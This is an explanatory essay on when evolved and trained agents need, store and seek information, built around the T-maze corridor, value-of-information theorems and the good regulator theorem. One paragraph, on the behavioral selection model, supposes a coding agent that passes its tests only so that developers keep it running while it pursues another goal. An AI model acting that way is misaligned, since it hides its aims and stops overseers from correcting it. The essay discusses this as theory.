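# Information and memory as instrumental goals of evolved and trained agents

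## Final goals, means, and what it is to be selected

Many agents have to learn something and remember it before they can reach their goals. A foraging animal has to learn where the food is. A delivery robot has to notice that a lift is out of order and remember this when it returns an hour later. In such cases information and memory look like instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Decision theorists, biologists and AI researchers have all studied when agents come to need information and when they come to seek it, but they have mostly used different terms.

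A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives deliberately odd examples, such as an artificial agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The same thing, such as knowledge, can be a final goal for one agent and a means for another. A historian may want to know how a war began for its own sake, while a general wants the same facts to win the next war. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that values knowledge only as a means has no reason to collect knowledge it cannot use, and may prefer to know less if learning takes time and effort.

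### Selected agents

A selected agent has its present form because earlier versions scored well on some measure, called the selection criterion. The criterion is reproductive success for organisms and usually reward for trained neural networks. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the connections behind what the network just did.

Migratory birds are the standard biological example. Migration takes a lot of energy, but natural selection kept it because birds that migrated left more offspring than birds that stayed. The immediate trigger in a particular bird may be the effect of day length on the concentration of a hormone in its brain. The bird's body uses the information that day length carries about the coming season, but the mechanism doesn't require the bird to have any idea of winter or offspring.

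In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker (2001) trained a network to move down a simulated corridor and turn one of two ways at the end. A "road sign" at the start showed which way was right. The network received a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. In corridors of up to 50 steps, it learned the task in every one of ten runs, which it could do only by storing the sign's information internally. Remembering was not itself rewarded, but training kept it because it led to reward.

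Selection does not show that the bird wants offspring or that the network wants reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes several quite different sets of motives that could earn top marks for an imagined coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and satisfying an automated grader. The agent might want reward itself. It might want something remote, like a great many paperclips, and score well so that its developers keep it running. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to one type of task. The argument is theoretical, and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the model omits how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. But the point here requires only that a criterion measuring nothing but behaviour cannot distinguish between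 motives that produce the same behaviour in training.

### Ultimate and proximate causes

Biologists separate these matters using a distinction that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1961. Ultimate causes explain why an organism has a trait, often by natural selection, while proximate causes are the immediate influences that produce or trigger it. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) write in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* that ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists, proximate explanations concern how it works, and a full understanding requires both. For example, a bird flew south both because migrants left more young and because the days grew shorter.

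Hunger shows how much an animal's goal can differ from the function for which selection favoured it. Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026), in *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, list hunger's hypothesised function as getting and eating food to keep the body in balance and the animal alive, but a hungry animal simply wants to eat. They also list curiosity, with the proposed function of acquiring new information and skills, though they call the whole list tentative. They note that different designs can serve the same function, so knowing a trait's function narrows down how it might work but doesn't determine it. An animal might explore because it finds novelty pleasant or because it expects to find food, and selection could have favoured either motive for the same reason.

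The distinction has critics. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that "ultimate cause" mixes two contrasts, one between historical and immediate causes and another between function and mechanism, and would drop the term. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, raise the deeper objection that mechanisms can feed back into selection. Mayr's picture suits migration because migrating does not change the seasons. But earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then exerts selection on the worms' organs for water balance. Selection therefore cannot always be treated as something fixed outside the organism. This could matter for memory, since an animal that leaves trails changes what its descendants need to remember. The two kinds of explanation should still be kept separate, and *Ultimate and proximate explanations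 of strong reciprocity*, a later contribution to the dispute, finds that both camps agree on this.

### The corridor

Bakker's task, usually called a T-maze, is a convenient running example because we can work out everything in it by hand. An agent starts in a corridor, where a sign shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then walks to the far end, where it can no longer see the sign and faces two doors that look the same on every trial. Whatever the agent is seeking is behind the door the sign indicated.

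An agent with no memory sees the same thing at the doors whichever sign it passed, so it must go left with the same probability, q, in both cases. It succeeds with probability q when left is correct and 1 − q when right is correct. Each happens half the time, so its overall chance of success is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. Elaborate reasoning therefore does no better than habit or a coin flip. An agent that remembers the sign is right every time. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of the task, in which the best policy has a value of 1.0 and the best policy that uses only the present observation has a value of 0.5.

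The calculation doesn't include the agent's final goal. The result is the same ½ whether the agent wants food, a mate or a box of paperclips, as long as what it wants is behind only one of the two doors. An agent that only wanted to reach the end of the corridor would have no use for the sign.

The corridor is a partially observable problem (formally, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP), meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything that matters for the choice. The hidden information may be something the agent saw earlier, like the sign, or something it has never seen. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with the game Battleship. In the paper's hardest version, the player learns only whether the last shot hit and has to remember where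 all the earlier shots went. A perfect record of those shots makes the player much better off, but the enemy ships are still hidden.

An agent can represent that remaining uncertainty with a belief state, which consists of the probabilities of the hidden facts given everything it has observed so far. Suppose the sign is right only 80 per cent of the time. After reading "left", the agent should give the left door a probability of 0.8. If a second, independent sign of the same quality also reads "left", the odds become 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or sixteen to one, and the probability rises to about 0.94. If the second sign reads "right", the agent is back at even odds. A correct belief state contains all the information about the hidden facts in the agent's history, so the agent can discard the history. Often it can keep even less than the belief state. For example, once it has passed the last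 sign, it only needs to know which door is more likely.

Regret measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. The memoryless agent succeeds half the time, so its regret is 0.5 per trial when the sign is always right. If the agent has a single sign that is right 80 per cent of the time, the best achievable success rate is 0.8, and its regret falls to 0.3.

The last of these quantities is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A reliable sign and the correct door share one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With four doors and four equally likely signs, they would share two bits. The 80-per-cent sign shares only about 0.28 of a bit with the correct door. Bits also measure what an agent holds in memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under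 Partial Observability* (2026) measured this in networks trained to copy an expert in the corridor. With a one-bit sign, the successful networks carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits up to the junction and none after it; with a two-bit sign, they carried exactly 2.00. The lower limit follows from the study's definition of success, which required a network to retain enough information at every step of the corridor. It is more interesting that most of the networks carried no surplus and that all of them dropped the information once it was no longer useful.

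### Useful, necessary, pursued

Three claims about the sign are easy to confuse: that its information would help, that no agent can reach a given score without it, and that the agent seeks it. Arguments about advanced agents often shift between these claims, and the best-known results do not all concern the same one. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns the third, because it is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Selection theorems concern the second. They are proofs that any agent scoring well enough on a class of tasks must have a certain internal structure.

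The claim that information is useful is the weakest and the easiest to test. We can give one agent more information than another, keep everything else equal, and compare their scores. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" when such a comparison shows a gap. But in a popular set of simulated movement tasks that hide either the positions or the velocities of a body's parts, they found that networks with memory and partial information more often than not beat memoryless networks with full information. Something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless networks, so we can't assume that an agent would do better with the information a task hides.

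The claim that memory is necessary is stronger, and it is incomplete without specifying the score the agent must reach. In the corridor, an agent needs no memory to score 0.5 and one full bit to score 1.0. Between these, the requirement rises with the score. For an agent to be right nine times in ten, its choice must share at least 0.53 bits of information with the sign.

The range of situations matters as much. If the prize were always on the left, an agent that always turned left would score 1.0 and could ignore the sign. If the prize were on the left in four trials out of five, the same habit would score 0.8. The agent needs memory to score high only because it has to succeed in both kinds of trial and sees the same view at the doors in each. Changing the range can also change what kind of memory the agent needs. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*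 (2026) strings many corridors together, each with a new sign that makes the previous one obsolete. An agent that only ever remembered the first sign would do well in the original task but badly in this one, where it has to replace the old sign in memory with each new one.

An agent can also find substitutes for internal memory. If it chalks an arrow on the floor by the sign and drags the chalk along to the doors, it doesn't need to remember which way the sign pointed. On a broad definition, memory is any state, inside the agent or left by it in its surroundings, through which past observations affect later actions. The chalk line then counts as memory, and only memory inside the agent has become dispensable. The agent can also store the bit in its own position, by hugging the left wall after a "left" sign and the right wall after a "right" one. To prevent this, the T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent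 Neural Networks* (2018) moves the player to the centre of the maze after a delay, wherever it was standing.

Designers do not always foresee what an agent will use in place of memory. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a task set in a room full of acid, where the colour of a column tells the agent which objects to pick up. The task was meant to require remembering the colour while the column was out of sight. In preliminary runs, an agent without memory learned to keep the column in view the whole time, even with walls in the way. Its current observation was therefore always enough, and it used no memory in any sense.

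Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, formalize this kind of substitution. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier. For example, anyone who sees a folded page corner knows that the page was once unfolded and that a reader stopped there. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be deleted from it and the shortened history will predict the next observation just as well. In their experiments, simple learning agents looked for a goal on a grid, and an agent with 16 adjustable weights for each action did better with the shortest path drawn on the floor than one with 64 weights and no path. This supports the idea more loosely than it may seem, because the weights measure how much an agent can learn about the whole grid rather than how well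 it can retain one past event, and in that experiment the researchers, not the agent, had drawn the path. Still, it shows that how much an agent has to store internally depends on what it can observe in its surroundings.

An agent may not pursue information even when the information is useful or necessary to it. In the basic corridor, the agent starts out facing the sign, so it has to remember the information but never has to look for it. Ni and colleagues built a second version in which the sign is one step behind the starting point, so a successful agent has to begin by walking away from the doors. Small transformers, networks that can use a long window of past observations, had solved the first version with corridors up to 1,500 steps long, but they failed the second once the length reached 250. They had enough memory, but they could not learn that a step backwards at the beginning was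 responsible for a reward hundreds of steps later, so they did not go and get the information they needed for a good score.

How an agent seeks information also depends on what it can do with what it finds. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents with better and worse memories in a T-maze where they had to make a detour to learn where to go. With perfect memory, the agent made the detour once and then went straight to the right place. With a 40 per cent chance of losing what it remembered, it learned to take extra looks, and at 70 per cent it learned to go back and check again. The agent with no memory skipped the detour and guessed, which was sensible because it would have forgotten what it had seen by the time it had to choose. The maze was the same in all four cases, so the usefulness of the information depended on whether the agent could retain it.

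Ordinary trials cannot show whether an agent that always steps back to the sign is pursuing information. It might step back because it expects to learn something from the sign, or only because training reinforced the backward step. One test would be to move the sign to the other side of the corridor, in plain view. An agent with only the habit would keep stepping back to the empty spot, whereas one that had information as an instrumental goal would go to the sign's new position. If it could already read the sign from the starting point, it would not step back.

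## What a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker

Decision theorists measure the value of information in the same units as the agent's payoff. Suppose the prize at the end of the corridor is worth 10, the two doors are equally likely to hide it, and the sign is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent can expect 5 if it ignores the sign and 8 if it follows it. The sign is worth the difference, 3, and the agent should give up no more than that to see it.

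In general, the value of information is the best expected payoff with a piece of information minus the best expected payoff without it. Let a be an action, θ the hidden state of the world, u(a, θ) the payoff, s the signal and E an expected value. Then:

V = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

In the first term, the agent waits for the signal and takes the best action given that signal, and its payoff is averaged over the signals it might receive. In the second, it chooses one action in advance. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calculates the value of information for two equally likely states, a payoff of 1 for matching the state and a signal that is right with probability q. The signal is worth q − ½, so if the payoff is 10 instead of 1, a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 3. Biologists make the same kind of comparison in terms of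 offspring when they calculate the fitness value of a cue.

### Information that changes no choice

Now suppose the prize is behind the left door nine times in ten. Without the sign, the agent goes left and expects 9. If the sign reads "left", the probability that the prize is behind the left door rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. If it reads "right", the probability falls to about 0.69, but left is still the better choice. The agent goes left either way, so the sign is worth nothing to it. If it always followed the sign, it would expect only 8.

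The sign still carries about 0.10 bits of information about which door is correct, and if it reads "right", the agent should become much less confident. But a change in belief affects the payoff only if it changes what the agent does. If the likelier door has prior probability p and the sign is correct with probability q, the sign is worth 10(q − p) when q is greater than p and nothing otherwise. A sign that was correct 95 per cent of the time would be worth 0.5 here.

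Two signs that are worthless separately can be valuable together. With the same 90-to-10 odds, two independent signs that are each 80 per cent accurate will both read "right" in one trial out of ten. The probability that the left door is correct is then only 0.36, so the agent should switch to the right door. The pair is worth 0.28, but the agent gains this only if it still remembers the first sign when it reads the second.

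Something similar happens when the odds start even. Once the agent has read one sign, a second of the same quality adds nothing, because it either confirms the choice or brings the agent back to even odds. But with a third sign, the agent can follow the majority and be right 89.6 per cent of the time, so the second and third signs together add 0.96. An agent that judged each sign only by its immediate benefit would stop after the first.

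### Good's theorem

The value of information was never negative in these examples. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it cannot be negative if the information is free and goes to a lone agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the calculations above. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which takes only a few lines.

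Let the Hᵢ be the hypotheses the agent is considering, uᵢⱼ the payoff of act j if Hᵢ is true, and E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results of a free observation. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

This is the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. The values for the sign in the corridor are as follows.

| Prior odds and act | Sign reads "left" | Sign reads "right" | Total |
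|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, go left | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Even odds, go right | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 90 to 10, go left | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 90 to 10, go right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

An agent that doesn't look has to choose one row for all the columns, so its best expected payoff is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks can choose a different row for each column. It does best by taking the largest entry in each, since that act has the highest expected payoff after that result, and its expected payoff is then Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). This sum cannot be smaller, because the largest entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in the best single row. The two are equal when one act is at least as good as every other in every column, as going left is at 90 to 10.

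The theorem rules out an agent that expects, before looking, to do worse by looking. Looking can still hurt in a particular case. A sign that is right 80 per cent of the time misleads one agent in five, including some that would have guessed correctly without it.

Good was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. If one probability is correct relative to a little evidence and another is correct relative to a lot, why should we prefer to act on the second? The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage proved one independently in 1954, as part of a theory that derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Torsell also cites the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued in 1931 that someone making a series of bets expects to gain at least as much with more information as with less.

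Good also considered the objection that he had justified only gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. He replied that existing evidence is a kind of record and that consulting a record is an observation. This extends the theorem to memory, so a lone Bayesian never expects to lose by recalling a past observation if recalling it uses no resources.

### Comparing signals for every purpose

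Which of two signals is worth more usually depends on the decision. For example, a building has a left and a right room on each of its two floors, and a prize is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. One sign gives the correct floor and another gives the correct side, so each carries one bit. An agent that only has to send a lift to the correct floor needs the floor sign and has no use for the side sign. The reverse is true for an agent that only has to choose a side.

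The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling is a signal that can be produced by randomly altering another signal's reading without knowing the true state. For example, reversing the reading of a sign that is right 90 per cent of the time, with a one-in-eight chance each time, produces a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time. We can write each signal as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each reading. Then P is a garbling of Q if P = QM for some table M whose entries are non-negative and whose rows each add up to 1.

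Blackwell's theorem is that P is a garbling of Q exactly when Q is worth at least as much as P in every decision problem and for every prior. One direction is easy to prove. If P is a garbling of Q, an agent with Q can do the garbling itself and then act just as it would have with P, so it can do at least as well.

For the other half, suppose P is not a garbling of Q. Then P allows some pattern of behaviour, meaning a probability for each action in each state, that Q does not. The patterns Q allows form a convex set, so a plane can separate this extra pattern from all of them. If we use the plane's coefficients as the payoffs for each action in each state, P is worth more than Q.

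Forgetting is also a garbling. Liang notes that seeing two readings and forgetting the second is statistically the same as seeing only one. A lone Bayesian agent that forgets therefore can't expect to do better than one with perfect memory, whatever its final goal, though it may do just as well for some goals.

Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of signals unranked, including the floor and side signs. Counting bits ranks every pair. A garbling never carries more mutual information than the original, but a signal with more bits can still be worth less to a given agent. If the floor sign were slightly unreliable, it would carry less information than the side sign, but the agent operating the lift would still prefer the floor sign. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes an ordering that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's. It applies when the state keeps changing and the agent can repeat the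 same observation many times before it decides.

### Trying and remembering

In the corridor, the agent can read the sign without giving anything up. Often, though, an agent can only learn how good an option is by trying it, and it may have to accept a lower payoff while it does. This is the trade-off between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (taking the option that looks best now).

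Suppose a safe option pays 0.6 every round, and an unknown option is equally likely to pay 1 every round or nothing every round. In a single round the safe option is better, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With N rounds to play, the agent can try the unknown option once, keep it if it pays, and otherwise switch to the safe one. The first round still averages 0.5, but each later round averages 0.8, because the agent gets 1 if the trial succeeded and 0.6 if it failed. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.8(N − 1) = 0.8N − 0.3, compared with 0.6N for an agent that always plays safe. The trial is worthwhile if there are at least two rounds. The expected totals with and without it are 1.3 and 1.2 over two rounds, and 7.7 and 6 over ten.

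All of this gain depends on memory. An agent that forgets the result of the trial faces the same even odds in the second round as in the first, so it does best to go back to the safe option. The trial then lowers its total payoff by 0.1, however many rounds are left. Memory without the trial adds nothing, because an agent that takes only the safe option never learns anything about the other one. Over ten rounds, an agent that runs the trial and remembers the result earns 1.7 more than one that always takes the safe option.

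A trial can be worthwhile even if the agent may forget the result. If the agent keeps the result permanently with probability m and otherwise loses it at once, the expected gain from a trial over N rounds is 0.2m(N − 1) − 0.1. With a one-in-ten chance of remembering, the agent needs at least seven rounds for the trial to be worthwhile.

In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins solved a large class of these problems. In this class, the agent chooses one of several independent options each round, an option changes only when the agent chooses it, and a reward counts for a fixed fraction β of the same reward one round earlier. Gittins showed that the agent does best by calculating an index for each option separately and always choosing the option with the highest index. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever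 and trying the option with the freedom to switch to the payment later.

For the unknown option, the index λ satisfies λ = 0.5 + 0.5βλ, so λ = 1/(2 − β). An agent that cares only about the present round has β = 0, so its index is the average payoff of 0.5. At β = 0.9, the index is about 0.91. Everything above 0.5 comes from what the agent may learn and later use. The unknown option becomes better than the safe 0.6 once β exceeds one third. Because the index depends on the agent's current beliefs about the option, the agent has to remember its past results, or at least a summary of them, to use the index.

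The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had described a similar conflict around 1960, in the control of systems whose properties are partly unknown. For example, an autopilot may have to steer a ship whose response to the rudder is uncertain. Each rudder movement both steers the ship and provides information about its response, so it may be worth turning slightly more than the course requires. Feldbaum called this dual control. It is usually much harder than Gittins's problem, because the controller can't divide the problem into independent options and has to plan for every belief state it might later be in.

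### Reading value from a diagram

All these calculations need probabilities and payoffs, which are often unknown. An influence diagram leaves them out and shows only the variables in a decision problem, with arrows for which variables affect which others and for what the agent observes before it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves how much we can infer from such a diagram about the value of information in a problem with a single decision.

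In the corridor's diagram, arrows run from the location of the prize to the sign and to the payoff. Another arrow runs from the agent's choice of door to the payoff. The last arrow runs from the sign to the choice and means that the agent sees the sign before it chooses.

To test a variable X, we draw an arrow from X to the decision if there isn't one already. Then we look at every path between X and the payoffs that the decision affects, following arrows in either direction. X can have positive value if at least one path is open once we treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known. A path is open unless something on it blocks it, which happens in two ways:

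- A known variable W blocks a path when it passes an influence along (A → W → B) or is a common cause (A ← W → B).
- A variable W where two arrows meet (A → W ← B) blocks a path when neither W nor anything downstream of W is known.

In the corridor, the location of the prize is a common cause of the sign and the payoff. The agent doesn't know the location, so the path between them is open and the sign can be worth something. If the doors were glass, the agent would see where the prize is, which would block the path and make the sign worthless.

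Everitt and colleagues apply the test to an imagined university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades, but gender affects neither. The predictor therefore benefits from knowing the school but not gender. Race adds nothing as long as the predictor knows the school, but it becomes worth knowing if the designers withhold the school from it, so the value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows.

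A blocked variable has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. An open path guarantees only that some set of probabilities and payoffs fitting the diagram makes the variable valuable. The corridor has the same diagram at even odds and at 90 to 10, but the sign is worth 3 in one case and nothing in the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strengths of incentives. Their test also covers only variables that the decision does not influence, so it doesn't apply directly to exploration, where the agent's choice produces the information.

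### Reasons to refuse information

Looking usually takes time and energy, so an agent should walk back to the sign only if the information there is worth more than the time and energy the walk takes. At even odds it should accept any detour that lowers its payoff by less than 3, and at 90 to 10 it should accept none. Whatever the agent gives up to store information counts in the same way.

Some apparent exceptions to Good's theorem are cases where the knowledge itself does harm, so the theorem doesn't apply. For example, someone may decline a genetic test because a bad result would spoil the healthy years they have left. But if we assume a hidden harm whenever someone refuses information, the theorem can never show that a refusal was a mistake.

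Information can also hurt when other people have it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can prevent people from sharing risks. Suppose rain will fall on only one of two farms, with equal probability, and that farmer will earn 100 while the other earns nothing. Both farmers dislike risk, so we model their utility as the square root of income. If they agree beforehand to split the proceeds, each is sure of 50, with a utility of about 7.1. If a reliable public forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who expects rain will refuse. Before the forecast, each farmer then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5, so both would pay to stop the forecast.

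Good's theorem assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows, but here the forecast also changes what the neighbour will agree to. A farmer who could read the forecast in secret would benefit by signing when it was bad and refusing when it was good, for an expected utility of about 8.5. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that information will benefit an agent whose neighbours can find out what it knows.

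A more direct challenge comes from people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that such people can be rational, and that expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. In the simplest form of her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts with the worst possible payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that a one-half chance of an improvement gets a weight of one quarter.

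Suppose such an agent can take a sure 6 or open a box that holds 10 or nothing, with equal probability. A free lamp shows "full" or "empty" and is right 80 per cent of the time. Without looking, the agent values the box at 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 and takes the 6. If it saw "full", it would value the box at 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 and open it. If it saw "empty", it would take the 6.

If the agent looks, it therefore has a 0.4 chance of 10, a 0.5 chance of 6 and a 0.1 chance of nothing. It values this at 6 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.4² = 5.5, which is less than the 6 it can get without looking, so it refuses the free information. An agent that maximised expected utility would assign looking a value of 7, and so would look.

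There are two main replies. One is that looking at the lamp harms the agent only because it can't commit beforehand to taking the 6. The other is that the rule itself is irrational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, though Buchak maintains that their arguments fail. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable as a way of pursuing accurate beliefs, not just on practical grounds.

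Agents may also lack exact probabilities. Jay Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied cases where such agents would pay to avoid free information. For example, suppose we change the sign in the corridor so that its arrow either always points towards the prize or always points away from it, and the agent has no idea how likely either is. Before the agent reads the sign, the probability that the prize is behind the left door is exactly one half. After it reads "left", that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because it equals the unknown probability that the arrow points towards the prize.

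Now suppose the agent judges each option by its worst case and can take a sure 4 instead of choosing a door. Before reading the sign, it would choose a door, which is worth 5. After reading it, the worst case for either door is 0, so it would take the 4. Because it knows this in advance, it would give up as much as 1 to avoid seeing the sign. The example only works if the agent can't toss a coin to choose a door, since that would bring the value back to 5.

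The problem would again disappear if the agent could commit in advance, because a plan to go left whatever the sign reads is still worth 5. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) favours decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. An agent with imprecise beliefs could then rationally decline to read the sign, but would never have to.

Finally, an agent may misuse what it learns. In the earlier corridor, where the prize is on the left nine times in ten, an agent that forgets these odds whenever it sees a sign will follow the 80-per-cent sign and win 8 on average, when it could have averaged 9 without looking. An agent that uses the sign correctly gains nothing from it, so even a small chance of this mistake is a reason not to look.

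Whitmeyer (2023), in *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost*, identifies which rules for revising beliefs guarantee that more information is never worse. Bayes' rule does, but rules that show confirmation bias do not, nor do conservative rules, which move beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. With two possible states, a few other rules also give this guarantee. For example, an agent could follow Bayes' rule up to a probability of 0.9 and treat any stronger evidence short of certainty as if it gave exactly 0.9. With three or more states, an agent using any other rule with this guarantee would respond in nearly the same way to almost any evidence that left all the states possible.

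Whitmeyer's result is about a guarantee across all decision problems, but an evolved or trained agent may face only a few. A biased rule can still make good use of the signals the agent meets. But if the agent can't change the rule, selection may favour a design that ignores a signal that would have helped a Bayesian.

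## Proofs that a successful agent must store information

Calculating the value of a signal shows how much an agent gains by using it, but not that every successful agent must use it. We could prove the stronger claim by hand for the corridor, but the classical theory of partially observable problems contains no general proof. Work by Edward Sondik in the 1970s and by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues in the 1990s showed that an agent can act optimally if it bases every choice on its belief state. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that such results describe one way to build an optimal agent. They leave open whether an agent without anything like a belief state could do equally well.

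An agent can sometimes act optimally without storing its full belief state. Suppose it passes two independent signs, each right 80 per cent of the time, and must then choose a door. It can choose optimally with a single bit of memory, by going right if both signs read "right" and left otherwise. The belief state can't be recovered from that bit, because the bit doesn't distinguish two "left" signs from two signs that disagree. A proof that an agent must store more than this has to use tasks in which that distinction affects the best choice.

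### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at a general proof came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that controlling a system requires modelling it. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant, and the hunter's brain has to compensate for variations in the bird's angle, the wind and the light for the shot to hit. They concluded that a brain can regulate successfully and efficiently for survival only if it learns by forming models of its environment.

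Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits, so an outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h. This function makes the regulator a "model" of the system in their sense.

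For the proof, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that over all states A occurs 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose A more often in that state, making the overall split 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. It could still alternate between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but this wouldn't reduce the entropy, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes one of them.

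Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, although their title refers to every good regulator. They call these exceptions unnecessarily complex. A more serious problem is that their definition of "model" requires very little. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that just copied the system's state as its output would qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that h, the mapping from states to actions, could assign the same action to every state, so even a regulator that ignored the state would count as a model.

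The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so it has no hidden facts to infer and no reason to remember anything. Conant and Ashby's variables can include earlier events, so a regulator with memory fits their scheme, but the theorem doesn't require memory.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example, credited to Scholten, of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F. This thermostat counts as good because the temperature is very predictable. In the comments, one reader objects that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. The author replies that repeating the diagram once for each moment can represent this feedback, but the reader doubts that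 this works for a process in continuous time.

Conant and Ashby thought feedback of this sort was inferior to sensing the cause of a disturbance directly. A cow's brain, for example, makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools, but nerves in the skin usually detect the cold air before the blood has cooled at all. Still, a thermostat that reacts only to errors keeps a room comfortable without anything an engineer would normally call a model.

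### A memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only an observation X, such as a sign, and tries to maximise its expected payoff instead of minimising entropy. If two observations give the same probabilities for the hidden state S, the regulator faces the same decision after both, so the same action is best. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore equivalent to one that calculates the probabilities of S from X, discards X and acts on the probabilities.

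The word "equivalent" matters here, because a table that listed the right action for each observation would behave the same way without working out any probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 essay that proves the corresponding result for minimising entropy, stresses that theorems of this type concern the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs rather than its internal structure.

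In the second stage, the regulator receives data X, stores some memory M of them, and then loses access to X. A second input, Y, later determines which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces, and it must choose its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth proves that under certain conditions M must correspond one-to-one to the posterior distribution of S given X, which is the belief state after the first round of data.

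The example of the two signs shows why the later input matters. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and at the doors the agent receives an offer it could not have predicted, to take a sure 7 instead of choosing a door. If both signs read "left", the left door is worth about 9.4, so the agent should refuse the 7 and go left. If both read "right", it should go right. If they disagreed, each door is worth only 5, so it should take the 7. One bit of memory is no longer enough, because there are now three possible best actions. But the agent still does not need to remember which of two disagreeing signs came first, since the order affects no decision. The smallest sufficient memory has three states, one for each possible belief state.

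Wentworth's proof generalises both parts of this example. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same strategy is best after both, and a memory that told them apart would contain more than it needs. If they lead to different posteriors, there is some game in which the best actions differ, and a regulator that had merged the two in memory would make a mistake in that game. A minimal optimal memory therefore separates two sets of data exactly when their posteriors differ. The conditions are as follows:

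- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The later input can select from so many games that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one of them.

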